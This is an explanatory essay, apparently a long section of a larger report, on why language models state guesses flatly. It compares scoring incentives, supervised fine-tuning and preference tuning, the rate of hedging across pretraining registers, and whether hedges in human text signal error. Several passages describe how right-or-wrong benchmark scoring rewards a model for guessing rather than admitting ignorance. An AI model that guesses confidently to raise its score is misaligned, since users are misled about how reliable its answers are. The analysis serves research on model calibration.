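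The first part of their answer is that pretraining produces the errors, because some facts follow no pattern and a model can learn them only by seeing them often enough. In their formal model, a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

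This holds even if the training text sometimes contains "I don't know". The formal model assumes that this reply appears at a fixed rate for each question, regardless of what the language model has learned. The same is true of the biographers' hedges on 2% of birth dates, so this part of the argument is close to the copying explanation.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors then survive later training because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero.

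An error penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p)k.

Kalai and colleagues propose setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold, so that guessing is worthwhile only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 3 for a threshold of 75%, although the paper's text gives the second as 2. The table applies this rule to Clara Voss and Emil Tarn, the invented people from the birth-date example, and to a question that the model has a 60% chance of getting right.

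| Question | Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, penalty 1 | Guess, penalty 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's birth date | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A middling question | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Emil's birth date | 1 in 3,650 | 0.0003 | −1.00 | −3.00 | 0 |

Without a penalty, even Emil's date is worth a guess. With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only the question about Clara.

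Small gains of this kind can decide a ranking. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 600. The other guesses, gets 40 right and scores 640, so it ranks higher despite giving 360 false answers. If each error lost 3 points, the guessing model would score −440.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale and may give partial credit, but a model that admits ignorance may still score lower than one that gives a fair answer containing errors.

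Benchmarks can affect a model through what developers do with them. Developers may keep the training methods that raise benchmark scores, or they may use right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in training itself. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations are not the direct cause of hallucinations but says that they set the wrong incentives. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, co-author Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". It shows that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, but it doesn't measure how much guessing the scoring has caused. The version for the journal Nature puts the scoring argument in its title, according to Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

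### Why scoring explains answers better than wording

Even if the scoring argument is right, it leaves most of the tone unexplained, because a model could hedge every guess without losing a point. A grader looking for a date gives "Probably 3 May 1874" the same mark as "3 May 1874". Multiple-choice tests score only the chosen letter, and SWE-bench scores code by running tests on it.

Kalai and colleagues recognise this limit. They say their analysis concerns "the top-level decision of what is said", and they list hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. Their argument does predict precise wording, even when a model has only vague information, because "September 30" can win the point for a birthday and "Sometime in autumn" can't. That precision may well make a guess sound more authoritative.

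Error penalties wouldn't bring back hedges either, because "Probably 3 May 1874" would lose as many points as "3 May 1874" if the date were wrong. A model trained with such penalties would answer "I don't know" more often, but the penalties wouldn't train it to word an answer that is 60% likely to be right differently from one that is 95% likely.

For that, the scoring has to take expressed confidence into account. A Brier-type reward does so by subtracting the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and states a confidence of c. Its average reward is

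1 − [0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c²].

This is highest at c = 0.6, where it comes to 0.76. Claiming complete certainty earns only 0.60.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested several rewards on three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. In one comparison, a Qwen model trained on mathematics problems became overconfident when the reward depended only on correct answers, but was well calibrated after training with Brier-type rewards. The other models and datasets showed a similar trend, except for one Qwen model that often gave answers in an invalid format. These results support the idea that right-or-wrong scoring during training leaves a model overconfident. However, like the experiments by Leng and colleagues, the paper concerns confidence stated as a number. A model could learn to report suitable numbers while its ordinary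 prose stayed uniformly confident.

### The example answers in between

Supervised fine-tuning partly fits both sides of the dispute, because it is later training but, like pretraining, teaches a model to imitate text. If the example answers are assured, the model could be copying its tone from them rather than from the pretraining data.

Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in up to 10,000 examples from each collection. Boosters outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In all but Aya, however, they classed most of the markers as neutral, ambiguous or dependent on context, so the balance between boosters and hedges means less in those three collections.

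The word list is another reason for doubt. It classes "will", "must", "should" and "have to" as boosters, so "You must preheat the oven" adds to the total even though it expresses no confidence in a fact. "Fact", "evidence" and "principle" are also classed as boosters. So are "I believe" and "likely", although the question-answering systems in *Don't Pick a Winner* used both for lower-confidence claims. The hedges include "kind of", which could match "a kind of cheese". The ambiguous group may owe much of its size to "can", which is very common in advice.

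Better counts would still answer only part of the question. Comparing hedges with boosters doesn't measure the share of claims that have no marker at all, and most of what users read is plain statements. The counts also can't show whether the examples fit what a particular model has learned, which is Schulman's concern.

Preference tuning of one model can also influence the supervised fine-tuning of another. OpenHermes-2.5 consists of text that other models generated. If those models had already gone through preference tuning, a new model trained on their text could pick up the effects of their judges' taste by imitation, without preference tuning of its own. An assured tone in a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning would then be copied from chat models rather than from encyclopedias.

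### Where the predictions differ

If preference tuning creates the tone, a chat model should hedge less than its base model even when both write expository prose. Zhou and colleagues report a shift of this kind, with base models using more hedges than boosters and preference tuning reversing the balance. Two chat models with the same pretraining should also differ in tone if their reward models differ, as Leng and colleagues found for stated confidence. The copying explanation predicts neither result. It does predict that a chat model will hedge more when a conversation reads like a forum thread. If preference tuning creates the tone, the model might not hedge more there, because judges who dislike hedges might well dislike them in that setting too.

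The scoring explanation makes its clearest predictions about whether a model attempts a question. Training with right-or-wrong rewards should make a model attempt more questions that it can't answer correctly, and penalizing errors should make it decline more of them. Copying alone gives no reason to expect either change. The scoring explanation makes no prediction about hedging, so a model that attempts every question and hedges its guesses well isn't evidence against it.

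The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to tell apart from that of pretraining, because either would lead a model to hedge the way the text it imitates does. To separate them, researchers would have to change either the pretraining text or the example answers used in fine-tuning while keeping the other the same.

All these explanations could apply to the same answer. Pretraining could leave a model with a 2% chance of hedging Emil's birth date, as in the biographers' text. Right-or-wrong scoring could then make the model give a date when it might otherwise have declined to answer. A slight bias among judges, with the same β as before, would reduce the chance of hedging from 2% to about 0.3%.

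In that case preference tuning would have removed hardly any hedges, because the base model produced so few. If the base model had hedged 20% of such answers, later training would have created most of the flat tone. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often base models hedge and how often people hedge in the text those models learn from.

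## How often encyclopedic, news and web text hedges

The copying explanation depends on expository text rarely hedging. Hand counts support this for encyclopedias, where wording such as "may" or "probably" appears about five times in every 100 sentences, but encyclopedia articles are only a small part of pretraining data. Research papers hedge much more. News falls between the two, and exactly where depends on whether "Police believe the driver fled" counts as a hedged claim.

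### What models read

Developers get most pretraining text from web crawls, which don't record what kind of writing each page contains. Researchers can sort the pages afterward with a classifier, a small model that assigns them to categories. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for each category in the English part of HPLT v2, a large public collection of web text.

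| Register | Examples | Tokens (billions) | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 24% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 19% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 15% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 15% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 11% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | 11% |
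| How-to, spoken and lyrical text | Recipes, interviews, songs | 152 | 5% |

The shares are approximate because the classifier can give a page several labels or none. Some counts are also inconsistent. Descriptions of people and things total 781 billion tokens, although they should be only one part of informational description. News, which is part of narrative, accounts for 404 billion tokens, about 14% of the total.

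Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, divided a different crawl of 200 billion tokens into 24 narrower formats. "Knowledge articles", which have a neutral style and come from a reputable source or a moderated site such as Wikipedia, made up only 3.6% of the text. News articles made up 9.0% and academic writing 2.7%, while personal blogs made up 22.9% and comment sections 8.3%.

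The share of web text that counts as expository therefore depends on how broadly the category is defined. Knowledge articles, news and academic writing add up to 15% in the narrower scheme, while informational description and news add up to almost 39% in the broader one. Most web text is not expository under either scheme. Biber, Egbert and Davies found a similar mixture on the searchable web, with narrative the most common and opinion and informational description also very common. Many pages were hybrids, such as narratives that also argue for an opinion.

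This rules out a cruder version of the copying explanation, in which models sound sure because nearly all their training text sounds like an encyclopedia. The copying explanation itself can still hold, because it requires only that a model answer factual questions in expository prose.

The usual explanation also leaves out advertising. Commercial text takes up slightly more of HPLT v2 than news does, and product pages alone make up 11.5% of the crawl that Wettig and colleagues sorted, more than news articles do. Sellers have little reason to hedge claims about their products. Models may also learn an assured tone from sales pages, though neither study counted hedges.

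### Counting hedges by hand

The most careful counts come from people who read each sentence and mark the words that express uncertainty. Overlapping teams, mostly at the University of Szeged in Hungary, have done this for Wikipedia articles, news reports and biomedical texts.

*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition to build programs that detect uncertain sentences, which used one of the best-known collections of text labeled for uncertainty. Annotators classed 4,718 of 20,745 Wikipedia sentences (23%) as uncertain, but only 790 of 5,003 sentences from biomedical papers (16%). Taken at face value, these figures mean that encyclopedia writers hedge more than scientists, which would contradict the premise.

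The Wikipedia figure probably overstates how common vague wording is, because the team did not choose paragraphs at random. They started with paragraphs that Wikipedia's editors had flagged for vague wording, listed the most frequent vague phrases in a sample of these, and then gathered more paragraphs with and without those phrases. This gave the competing programs plenty of examples to learn from.

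The annotators also marked different things in the two kinds of text, speculation in the biomedical papers and "weasel words" in Wikipedia. "Weasel words" is Wikipedia's term for wording that sounds informative but is vague or evasive. The list of typical weasel words includes "probably" and "perhaps", but also "excellent", "legendary", "clearly" and "obviously". The last two are boosters, so annotators could mark a sentence as uncertain because its writer sounded too sure.

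Vincze (2013), in *Weasels, Hedges and Peacocks*, sorted the same Wikipedia text into finer categories. Vague sources, as in "Some have claimed", appeared in 16.8% of sentences. Vague quantities and degrees, such as "often" and "approximately", appeared in 18.3%, and unverifiable praise, such as "brilliant", in 6.5%.

Vincze calls expressions of vague quantity and degree "hedges", following an older use of the word in linguistics. But "The river often floods" states how frequently a river floods without expressing doubt, and a model could learn a uniformly confident tone from thousands of such sentences. The relevant wording here leaves the truth of a claim open, as "It may be raining" does. Vincze reports 1,171 instances of such wording in 20,756 sentences, or 5.6 per 100.

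A second collection, described in *Uncertainty Detection in Hungarian Texts* (Vincze, 2014), avoids the sampling problem by using randomly chosen paragraphs from the Hungarian Wikipedia. It also includes 300 crime reports from a Hungarian news site. The best biomedical figures come from *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), which covers radiology reports, abstracts and full papers.

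Biomedical annotators defined uncertainty broadly. Besides statements such as "It may be raining", they marked words such as "suppose", questions that a study had left open, and the "or" in a diagnosis of "viral or reactive airways disease". To make the comparison fairer, the last column of the table adds two of Vincze's other categories to the Wikipedia and news counts, belief ("He believes that the Earth is flat") and investigation (a sentence about what a study examined). All figures give the number of marked words or phrases per 100 sentences.

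| Text | Sentences | Doubt only | Doubt, belief and investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian Wikipedia, random paragraphs | 9,722 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| English Wikipedia, partly chosen for vague wording | 20,756 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| Hungarian crime news | 5,481 | 6.5 | 19.7 |
| Radiology reports | 6,383 | not given | 18.6 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 11,871 | not given | 23.3 |
| Biomedical papers | 2,670 | not given | 26.7 |

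The two definitions still match only loosely, so small differences in the last column mean little. But the gap between Wikipedia and biomedical papers is large enough to take seriously. On the broader definition, papers contain between two and a half and just over three times as many markers as Wikipedia.

Some sentences contain several markers, so the share of sentences with a hedge is lower than these figures. Vincze and colleagues found at least one hedge in 19.4% of sentences from nine full papers, 17.7% from abstracts and 13.4% from radiology reports. Adding the 15 papers in the CoNLL test set lowers the rate for full papers to about 17%.

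Even that figure understates how often scientists hedge claims that are open to doubt, because papers are full of sentences that need no hedge, such as one giving the temperature at which a laboratory stored its samples. Vincze and colleagues note that conclusions tend to contain significantly more uncertain or negative findings than descriptions of methods. Other fields may also hedge more than biomedicine. Vincze cites research showing that papers in the humanities contain significantly more hedges than papers in the sciences.

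Annotators don't fully agree on which words to mark as hedges. When two annotators independently marked speculative words in the full biomedical papers, their agreement score was about 78%, and agreement was lower for Vincze's categories of vague wording. The counts are precise enough to distinguish 8 from 27, but not 4.5 from 5.6.

### Where the premise holds

The premise that pretraining text is assertive holds well for encyclopedias. Wikipedia has 4.5 or 5.6 expressions of doubt per 100 sentences, so at least 94% of its sentences have none. A model that copied this pattern would sound sure nearly all the time.

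The premise that pretraining text is assertive fails for research papers, or at least needs weakening. A model that wrote like a biomedical researcher would hedge about one sentence in six, so users would be unlikely to complain that it always sounded certain.

The copying explanation therefore works only if models answer in the style of an encyclopedia rather than a journal. That is plausible for a question about a birth date or a capital city, but less so for a question about what causes a disease, which resembles the subject of a research paper. If models copy the style that fits the question, they should hedge more on open scientific questions than on simple facts.

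If the explanation is right, expository text should also hedge clearly less than forum posts do. None of the three hand-marked collections includes forum posts, so they can't be used to test this. Two indirect signs suggest that forum users hedge fairly often. BlenderBot, which was trained mainly on Reddit discussions, answered fewer than a third of trivia questions confidently. On question-and-answer sites, hedges are more common in answers than in questions, but that comparison doesn't show what share of answers contain hedges.

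### Why encyclopedias and newspapers avoid "probably"

Wikipedia tells its contributors to avoid statements that reflect their own opinions or lack support such as references, according to Farkas and colleagues. Its rule on weasel words covers claims that aren't attributed to an identifiable source. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) gives the example "It has been claimed that ...", which prevents readers from checking the source because it doesn't say who made the claim.

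Applying this rule can remove a writer's doubt along with the vagueness. Suppose an article says "It has been claimed that Emil Tarn was born in Graz." An editor who finds the claim in a biography can change the sentence to "Emil Tarn was born in Graz" and add a footnote, while an editor who finds no source can delete the sentence. Either way, the article loses a hedge. If the software that prepares the training text then drops the footnote, the model is trained on a plain statement with no sign of why the editor trusted it.

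The rule allows some expressions of doubt. Farkas and colleagues list "probable", "likely" and "perhaps" among typical weasel words, but they accept that the context can justify them. Wikipedia also remains vague despite the rule. In the Hungarian collection, vague sources and similar omissions appeared about 22 times per 100 sentences in Wikipedia and about 5 times in the crime reports. Vincze's category is broad, since it covers any sentence that leaves out a relevant "who" or "what", but the difference is still large. Wikipedia's editors often leave out whose view they are reporting, and they seldom write that a claim may be false.

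Newspapers handle doubtful claims by attributing them to someone. Vincze explains that when information has no identifiable, reliable source, news organisations either leave it out or use a phrase such as "according to unnamed sources". A reporter who writes "Police believe the driver fled" makes a plain statement about the police and leaves open whether the driver fled.

This habit explains why the figure for news triples in the table when the count includes belief. The Hungarian crime reports have 13 expressions of belief per 100 sentences, compared with about 3 in Wikipedia. Crime reporting may be an extreme case, since reporters have to be careful about calling a suspect guilty before a trial. Sports results and stock prices are harder to dispute, so news as a whole may contain fewer expressions of belief.

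Whether news supports the premise depends on what a model learns from these attributions. If it learns to repeat them, its answers will carry some of the doubt in the original reports. But an assistant answering from its training often has no particular source to cite. If it keeps the claim and drops the attribution, "Police believe the driver fled" becomes "The driver fled." A model could then learn an unhedged tone from news even though the reporters had been careful. The counts show that attributions are common in one kind of news, but they don't measure what happens to them in a model's answers.

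### Different words for different kinds of text

Registers differ in which epistemic markers appear as well as how often. Ulmer and colleagues searched news articles, books, Reddit comments and scientific preprints for percentages and a list of these markers. They took the markers from earlier studies, added suggestions from chat assistants and had a linguist check the list.

The frequencies varied considerably between domains. The number 100 was very common in newspaper articles, often because reporters quoted people who said they were completely certain. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in preprints. A reporter can stay neutral while quoting a footballer who is "100% certain" of winning, but the words "100% certain" still become part of the training data when a model is trained on the article.

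Ulmer and colleagues then checked whether the markers that are common in these texts are also common in the answers of commercial chat models. They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of items. Ignoring ties,

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order.

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. For epistemic markers, the scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, which means 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order in the texts' and the models' rankings. For percentages, the scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.47.

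The similar rankings are weak evidence that models copied their markers from human text. Any fluent writer of English uses "could" more than "conceivably", so the rankings would partly agree even if later training had set the model's tone. Rankings also don't measure how often a text hedges, since a writer who uses "may" once a page can have the same ranking as one who uses it in every sentence. Ulmer and colleagues also say they don't know whether the models trained on the texts they searched.

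Searching for listed words also miscounts hedges, because the same word can be a hedge in one text and not in another. The Szeged annotators marked "or" as speculative in 98% of its uses in radiology reports, where it usually separates possible diagnoses, but in only 9% of its uses in scientific abstracts. "Appear" expresses doubt in "The treatment appears to work" but not in "The larvae appear two days later."

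In the Hungarian study, a simple search for listed words made large errors when Vincze tested it against the hand annotations. Only 42% of its matches for words of doubt were correct, and it found only 30% of the words that the annotators had marked. A system that learned from annotated examples did better, but it didn't transfer well between registers. It found 52% of the expressions of belief in news reports when trained on other news, but only 11% when trained on Wikipedia. Reporters and encyclopedia writers seem to express belief differently, so a word list that suits one register may miss much of the uncertainty in another.

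Some sentences express doubt without a hedge. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found only a moderate correlation, 0.55, between the number of hedges in a sentence and how certain it sounded to raters. A call for further research into whether one thing causes another can express strong uncertainty without using any word from the usual lists of hedges. Counting hedges therefore probably makes research writing look more confident than it is.

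### Whether filtering makes training text plainer

Most developers now remove spam and duplicates from crawled web text before training on it. Many also use a quality filter, a program that scores each page and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If these filters favour encyclopedic pages, newer models may be trained on text with fewer hedges than older models were.

Wettig and colleagues measured how two common filters change the mix of formats. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a language model would rate as educational. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference set of mostly conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI chat model. The table shows some formats as a percentage of each collection.

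| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

FineWeb-Edu more than quadruples the share of knowledge articles, which should reduce hedging, and nearly halves the share of comment sections. But it also more than triples the share of academic writing, which hedges often. Wettig and colleagues didn't count hedges, so we have to estimate the net effect from the hand counts.

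Suppose knowledge articles contain 10 hedging expressions per 100 sentences, news articles 20 and academic writing 25, roughly in line with the broader definition used earlier. Filtering would then slightly lower the average across the three formats, from 18.5 to 16.7.

The effect on the whole collection is less clear, because these formats also grow from 15.3% of the text to 31.6%. Call the average for all other text r, and assume for simplicity that filtering doesn't change it. The overall averages are then

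before filtering: 2.8 + 0.847r

after filtering: 5.3 + 0.684r.

The filter leaves the overall hedging rate unchanged when r is about 15, meaning that blogs, comments, product pages and the rest average about 15 hedging expressions per 100 sentences. It lowers the overall rate if r is higher and raises it if r is lower. Filtering can therefore make a corpus more educational and also raise its hedging rate.

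DCLM-fasttext changes the mix in another direction, raising the share of comment sections by half and cutting the share of product pages by three quarters. If people hedge more in comments than on product pages, as seems likely, this would make the text less assertive.

A filter changes the mix of formats and also selects among pages of the same format. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues trained models on pages picked at random in the same proportions of topics and formats as the filtered collections. This achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks, but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. Most of DCLM-fasttext's benefit must therefore come from which pages it selects within each topic and format. It selects pages that resemble GPT-4 conversations, so the blogs and comments it keeps may be ones that already sound like a chat model. Assertive pages could then become more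 common even as comment sections make up a larger share of the data.

Developers who choose their data by benchmark results also have a reason to leave out forums. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on one register each, and the models trained on forum discussions scored noticeably worse than those trained on instructions, descriptions or opinion writing. Adding discussions to a mixture of higher-scoring registers also lowered the mixture's score. But news did badly and opinion did surprisingly well, so selecting for high scores doesn't simply favour impersonal prose. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning with questions that have a fixed correct answer, and didn't measure whether a model expressed doubt appropriately.

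Researchers could test the effect of filters by counting hedges in the same corpus before and after filtering. *Neurobiber* (2025) presents a fast program that could do part of this counting. It tags grammatical and stylistic features from the work of the linguist Douglas Biber, including "downtoners", such as "slightly", and "amplifiers", such as "extremely". Many downtoners weaken a description rather than the writer's commitment to it, so for a proper test researchers would also need to tag words such as "may" and "probably" and check a sample by hand.

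Rewriting could change the tone more than filtering does. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages and then train a new model on the result. A model instructed to write like a textbook might turn the forum answer "pretty sure it's Nouakchott, I changed planes there once" into "Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania." This keeps the fact but removes the writer's doubt and the reason for it. Different instructions could preserve the doubt.

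If a chat model rewrites pretraining text, the effects of its preference tuning can enter that text, just as they can enter fine-tuning examples. A base model's uniform confidence would then still come from pretraining, but not necessarily from the habits of human writers.

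## Whether hedges in human text show who is right

The copying explanation also assumes that hedges in human text don't show which writers or claims are reliable, but studies of forecasters, scientists and radiologists mostly suggest that hedging is weakly related to reliability. The direction of this relation can depend on whether one compares different writers or different claims by the same writer. A stronger relation would give models a better pattern of hedging to copy, although the hedges would still reflect the writer's doubt and not the model's ignorance.

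### Hedges and boosters on Stack Exchange

The best-known counts come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues searched the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, for five hedges and seven boosters. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
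| Hedges, such as "I think" and "it could be" | 222 | 436 |
| All boosters | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" alone | 245 | 69 |
| The other six boosters, such as "I'm sure" and "it must be" | 34 | 35 |

People who answered questions hedged about twice as often as people who asked them, and used boosters less than half as often. If answerers usually know more than askers, then hedging was more common here among the people who knew more.

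However, almost all of the difference in boosters comes from "I know". Someone who writes "I know how to sort the list, but it keeps crashing" is sure of something, but not of the answer to the question. Without that phrase, boosters are equally common in questions and answers. The difference in hedges depends less on one phrase. When "I think" is left out, the other four hedges are still about twice as common in answers as in questions.

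Zhou and colleagues also coded 100 samples of two expressions by hand to see why people used them. In questions, people used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or show that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and 22 times to narrow down the problem. In answers, they used "I think" 25 times to politely introduce an instruction or correction, such as "I think you meant to write...". The people who hedged therefore often understood the problem better than the people who sounded certain.

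The figure "100%" was just as misleading. The researchers excluded computer code and sampled 50 uses from questions and 50 from answers. Writers negated the figure in 44 of the 100 uses, and 22 of those expressed doubt, such as "I'm not 100% sure". Only 3 of the 100 claimed complete certainty.

These results show that a list of hedges and boosters is a poor guide to what writers feel. They don't show whether hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones, because the study compared askers with answerers and did not check whether any answer was right.

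### A weak relation or none

A model can't learn informative hedging from human text, however much of it there is, if hedged claims are wrong exactly as often as unhedged ones. But if hedged claims are wrong even 5 percentage points more often, the text contains a faint signal that a model trained on billions of sentences might learn.

*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring whether radiologists' hedges show who is right. The researchers collected 103,592 readings of chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees, who described their reasoning aloud, and compared each reading with the X-ray's original report. In 54.3% of readings the wording matched the outcome, meaning that the reader was confident and agreed with the report, or hedged and disagreed. In 23.0% the reader was confident but disagreed, and in 22.7% the reader hedged but agreed.

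A match of 54.3% sounds slightly better than a coin toss, but it doesn't settle whether the hedges were informative. Let d be the percentage of readings in which the radiologist hedged and disagreed. Hedge informativeness is then

d / (22.7 + d) − 23.0 / (77.3 − d).

This peaks at about 9 points when d is 27, and falls below zero when d is less than about 12 or more than about 42. Whatever the exact split, the relation was weak at best, and well below the 24 points that Sadi and colleagues found for current models on factual questions. The comparison is rough because the original report was one radiologist's opinion. Some readings that disagreed with it were probably correct, which would hide part of any real relation. The radiologists did hedge more when the image was poor, so their hedges were somewhat related to how hard the task was.

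One reason to expect a weak relation is that a hedge can point to an error only through two links. The wording has to reflect the writer's confidence, and the confidence has to reflect the writer's accuracy. If wording is related to accuracy only through confidence, and the relations are linear, the correlations multiply:

r(wording, accuracy) = r(wording, confidence) × r(confidence, accuracy).

Two moderate correlations of 0.4 would leave only 0.16.

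*When Confidence and Competence Collide* (Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2017) studied both links in an online geography game. Players explored street-level photographs of an unknown place, marked it on a map, and estimated whether they had found the right continent, country or region. They then discussed their guesses with teammates in a chat. More than half of the players misjudged how precise their own guess was.

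In an earlier version of the game, players rated their certainty from 0% to 100%. Among those who had found the right region, certainty tracked the distance between the guess and the true location, with a correlation of 0.41. Among those who guessed the wrong continent, whose doubt would have been most useful to their teammates, certainty was unrelated to distance.

The link between wording and confidence was weak too. Fu and colleagues took 747 pairs of teammates whose guesses were equally accurate and trained a program to pick the more confident teammate from their everyday vocabulary. It succeeded 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. The chats were short and full of misspellings, so a better program might succeed more often.

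Political experts show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts over two decades, according to Marquette Law School. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he explains that events the experts were 90% confident about happened about 70% of the time. The experts were overconfident, but if events they considered 60% likely happened half the time, listeners could still learn something from whether an expert said "almost certainly" or "probably".

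### Cautious writers and cautious claims

The clearest evidence on written hedges comes from forecasting, where researchers can later check who was right. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) used Good Judgment Open, a website where people estimate the chances of future events and can explain their reasoning. They ranked 2,284 forecasters by accuracy, adjusting for question difficulty, and compared the explanations of the best 500 with those of the worst 500.

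The best forecasters hedged significantly more. The strongest signs of a good forecaster included "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely", while those of a bad one included "it will be" and "there will be".

The program that identified uncertain sentences was trained on Wikipedia text that Farkas and colleagues labelled, so it may also have counted vague sources and other weasel words as uncertainty. This is less of a worry because a separate list of tentative words gave the same result.

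Zong and colleagues then looked at forecasts of company earnings by 19 financial analysts, comparing each analyst's more accurate notes with the same analyst's less accurate ones. The more accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements, the opposite of the earlier result. The researchers suggest that skilled forecasters express more uncertainty in general, but that any given person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. Analysts who hedged more also tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −0.24), which fits this suggestion but is weak evidence from so few people.

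The two patterns can cancel out when someone counts hedges across many writers. Suppose a careful writer and a bold one each make 100 claims.

| Invented writer | Hedged claims | Wrong when hedged | Plain claims | Wrong when plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Bold | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 36 (40%) |
| Both together | 90 | 30 (33%) | 110 | 38 (35%) |

Each writer's hedged claims are wrong 20 percentage points more often than their plain ones, but the relation disappears when the writers' claims are combined. A large collection of text could therefore show no relation between hedging and error even if every writer's hedges were informative. A language model could do better than a simple count, because the earlier sentences of a document help it predict how that author hedges.

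Publishing may also favour confident writers. In the same interview, Tetlock describes a producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who gives reasons on both sides and expects little change. He argues that the media prefer the first kind, although such experts forecast less well on average. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2006) reports that experts who tended to frame arguments as "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less in the limelight (r = 0.28). He adds that causality probably runs both ways, since confident experts may also seek more attention.

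If this preference extends to opinion columns and news interviews, pretraining text contains more from confident, less accurate experts than from cautious, more accurate ones. That would lower both the hedging rate and the accuracy of the text. The correlations are modest, though, and they concern a style of argument rather than individual hedges.

Scientific papers show a different pattern. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) collected 299 attempts to repeat published studies, mostly in psychology. Of these attempts, 42% succeeded. The researchers tested whether the wording of the original study predicted whether the attempt succeeded, controlling for the study's topic, authors, sample size and statistical results.

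Studies that replicated contained more words from a "certainty" category, while those that failed contained more from a "future tense" category that includes "may" and "might", though chance could plausibly explain this second difference. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that researchers often have a hunch about how solid a result is, which affects how they write. If so, scientists' hedges carry some information about how solid their results are.

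The categories fit hedges and boosters badly. "Certainty" includes "all", "total" and "completed", as in "all participants completed the task", and "future tense" includes "will" and "then". The analysis did not pick out the list's category of tentative words, which is closer to hedging. Adding all the wording to the background information also improved the predictions only a little, raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance level.

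### What else people use hedges for

If hedges only ever expressed doubt, they would probably track errors better. They also have social uses, which weaken the signal in different ways.

Writers sometimes hedge out of politeness, even when they are sure of a claim. Suppose that sincerely hedged claims are wrong 40% of the time and plain claims 10% of the time. If half of all hedges are merely polite, and the claims they mark are as reliable as plain ones, hedged claims will be wrong only 25% of the time. The gap in error rates that makes hedges informative shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15, even though writers judge their own knowledge as well as before.

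People can also hedge to persuade. In the geography game, "might", "maybe" and "probably" were more typical of the more confident of two equally accurate teammates, while "guess" and "could" were more typical of the less confident one. Fu and colleagues suggest that confident players may soften their proposals to persuade others gently. Hedges of this kind become more likely as the writer's confidence rises, which reverses the usual signal.

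Writers hedge to avoid blame even when they have very little doubt. Suppose a doctor's colleagues respond to a needless hedge with 1 unit of irritation, and to a flat statement that turns out wrong with 19 units of blame. If the chance of error is e, the average penalty is 19e for a flat statement and 1 − e for a hedged one, so the doctor does better to hedge whenever e is above 5%. The doctor will then write the same "possibly" for a diagnosis that is 94% likely to be right and for one that is 50% likely. Someone who faces less blame would start hedging only at a higher level of doubt, so the same word from two writers can reflect very different chances of error.

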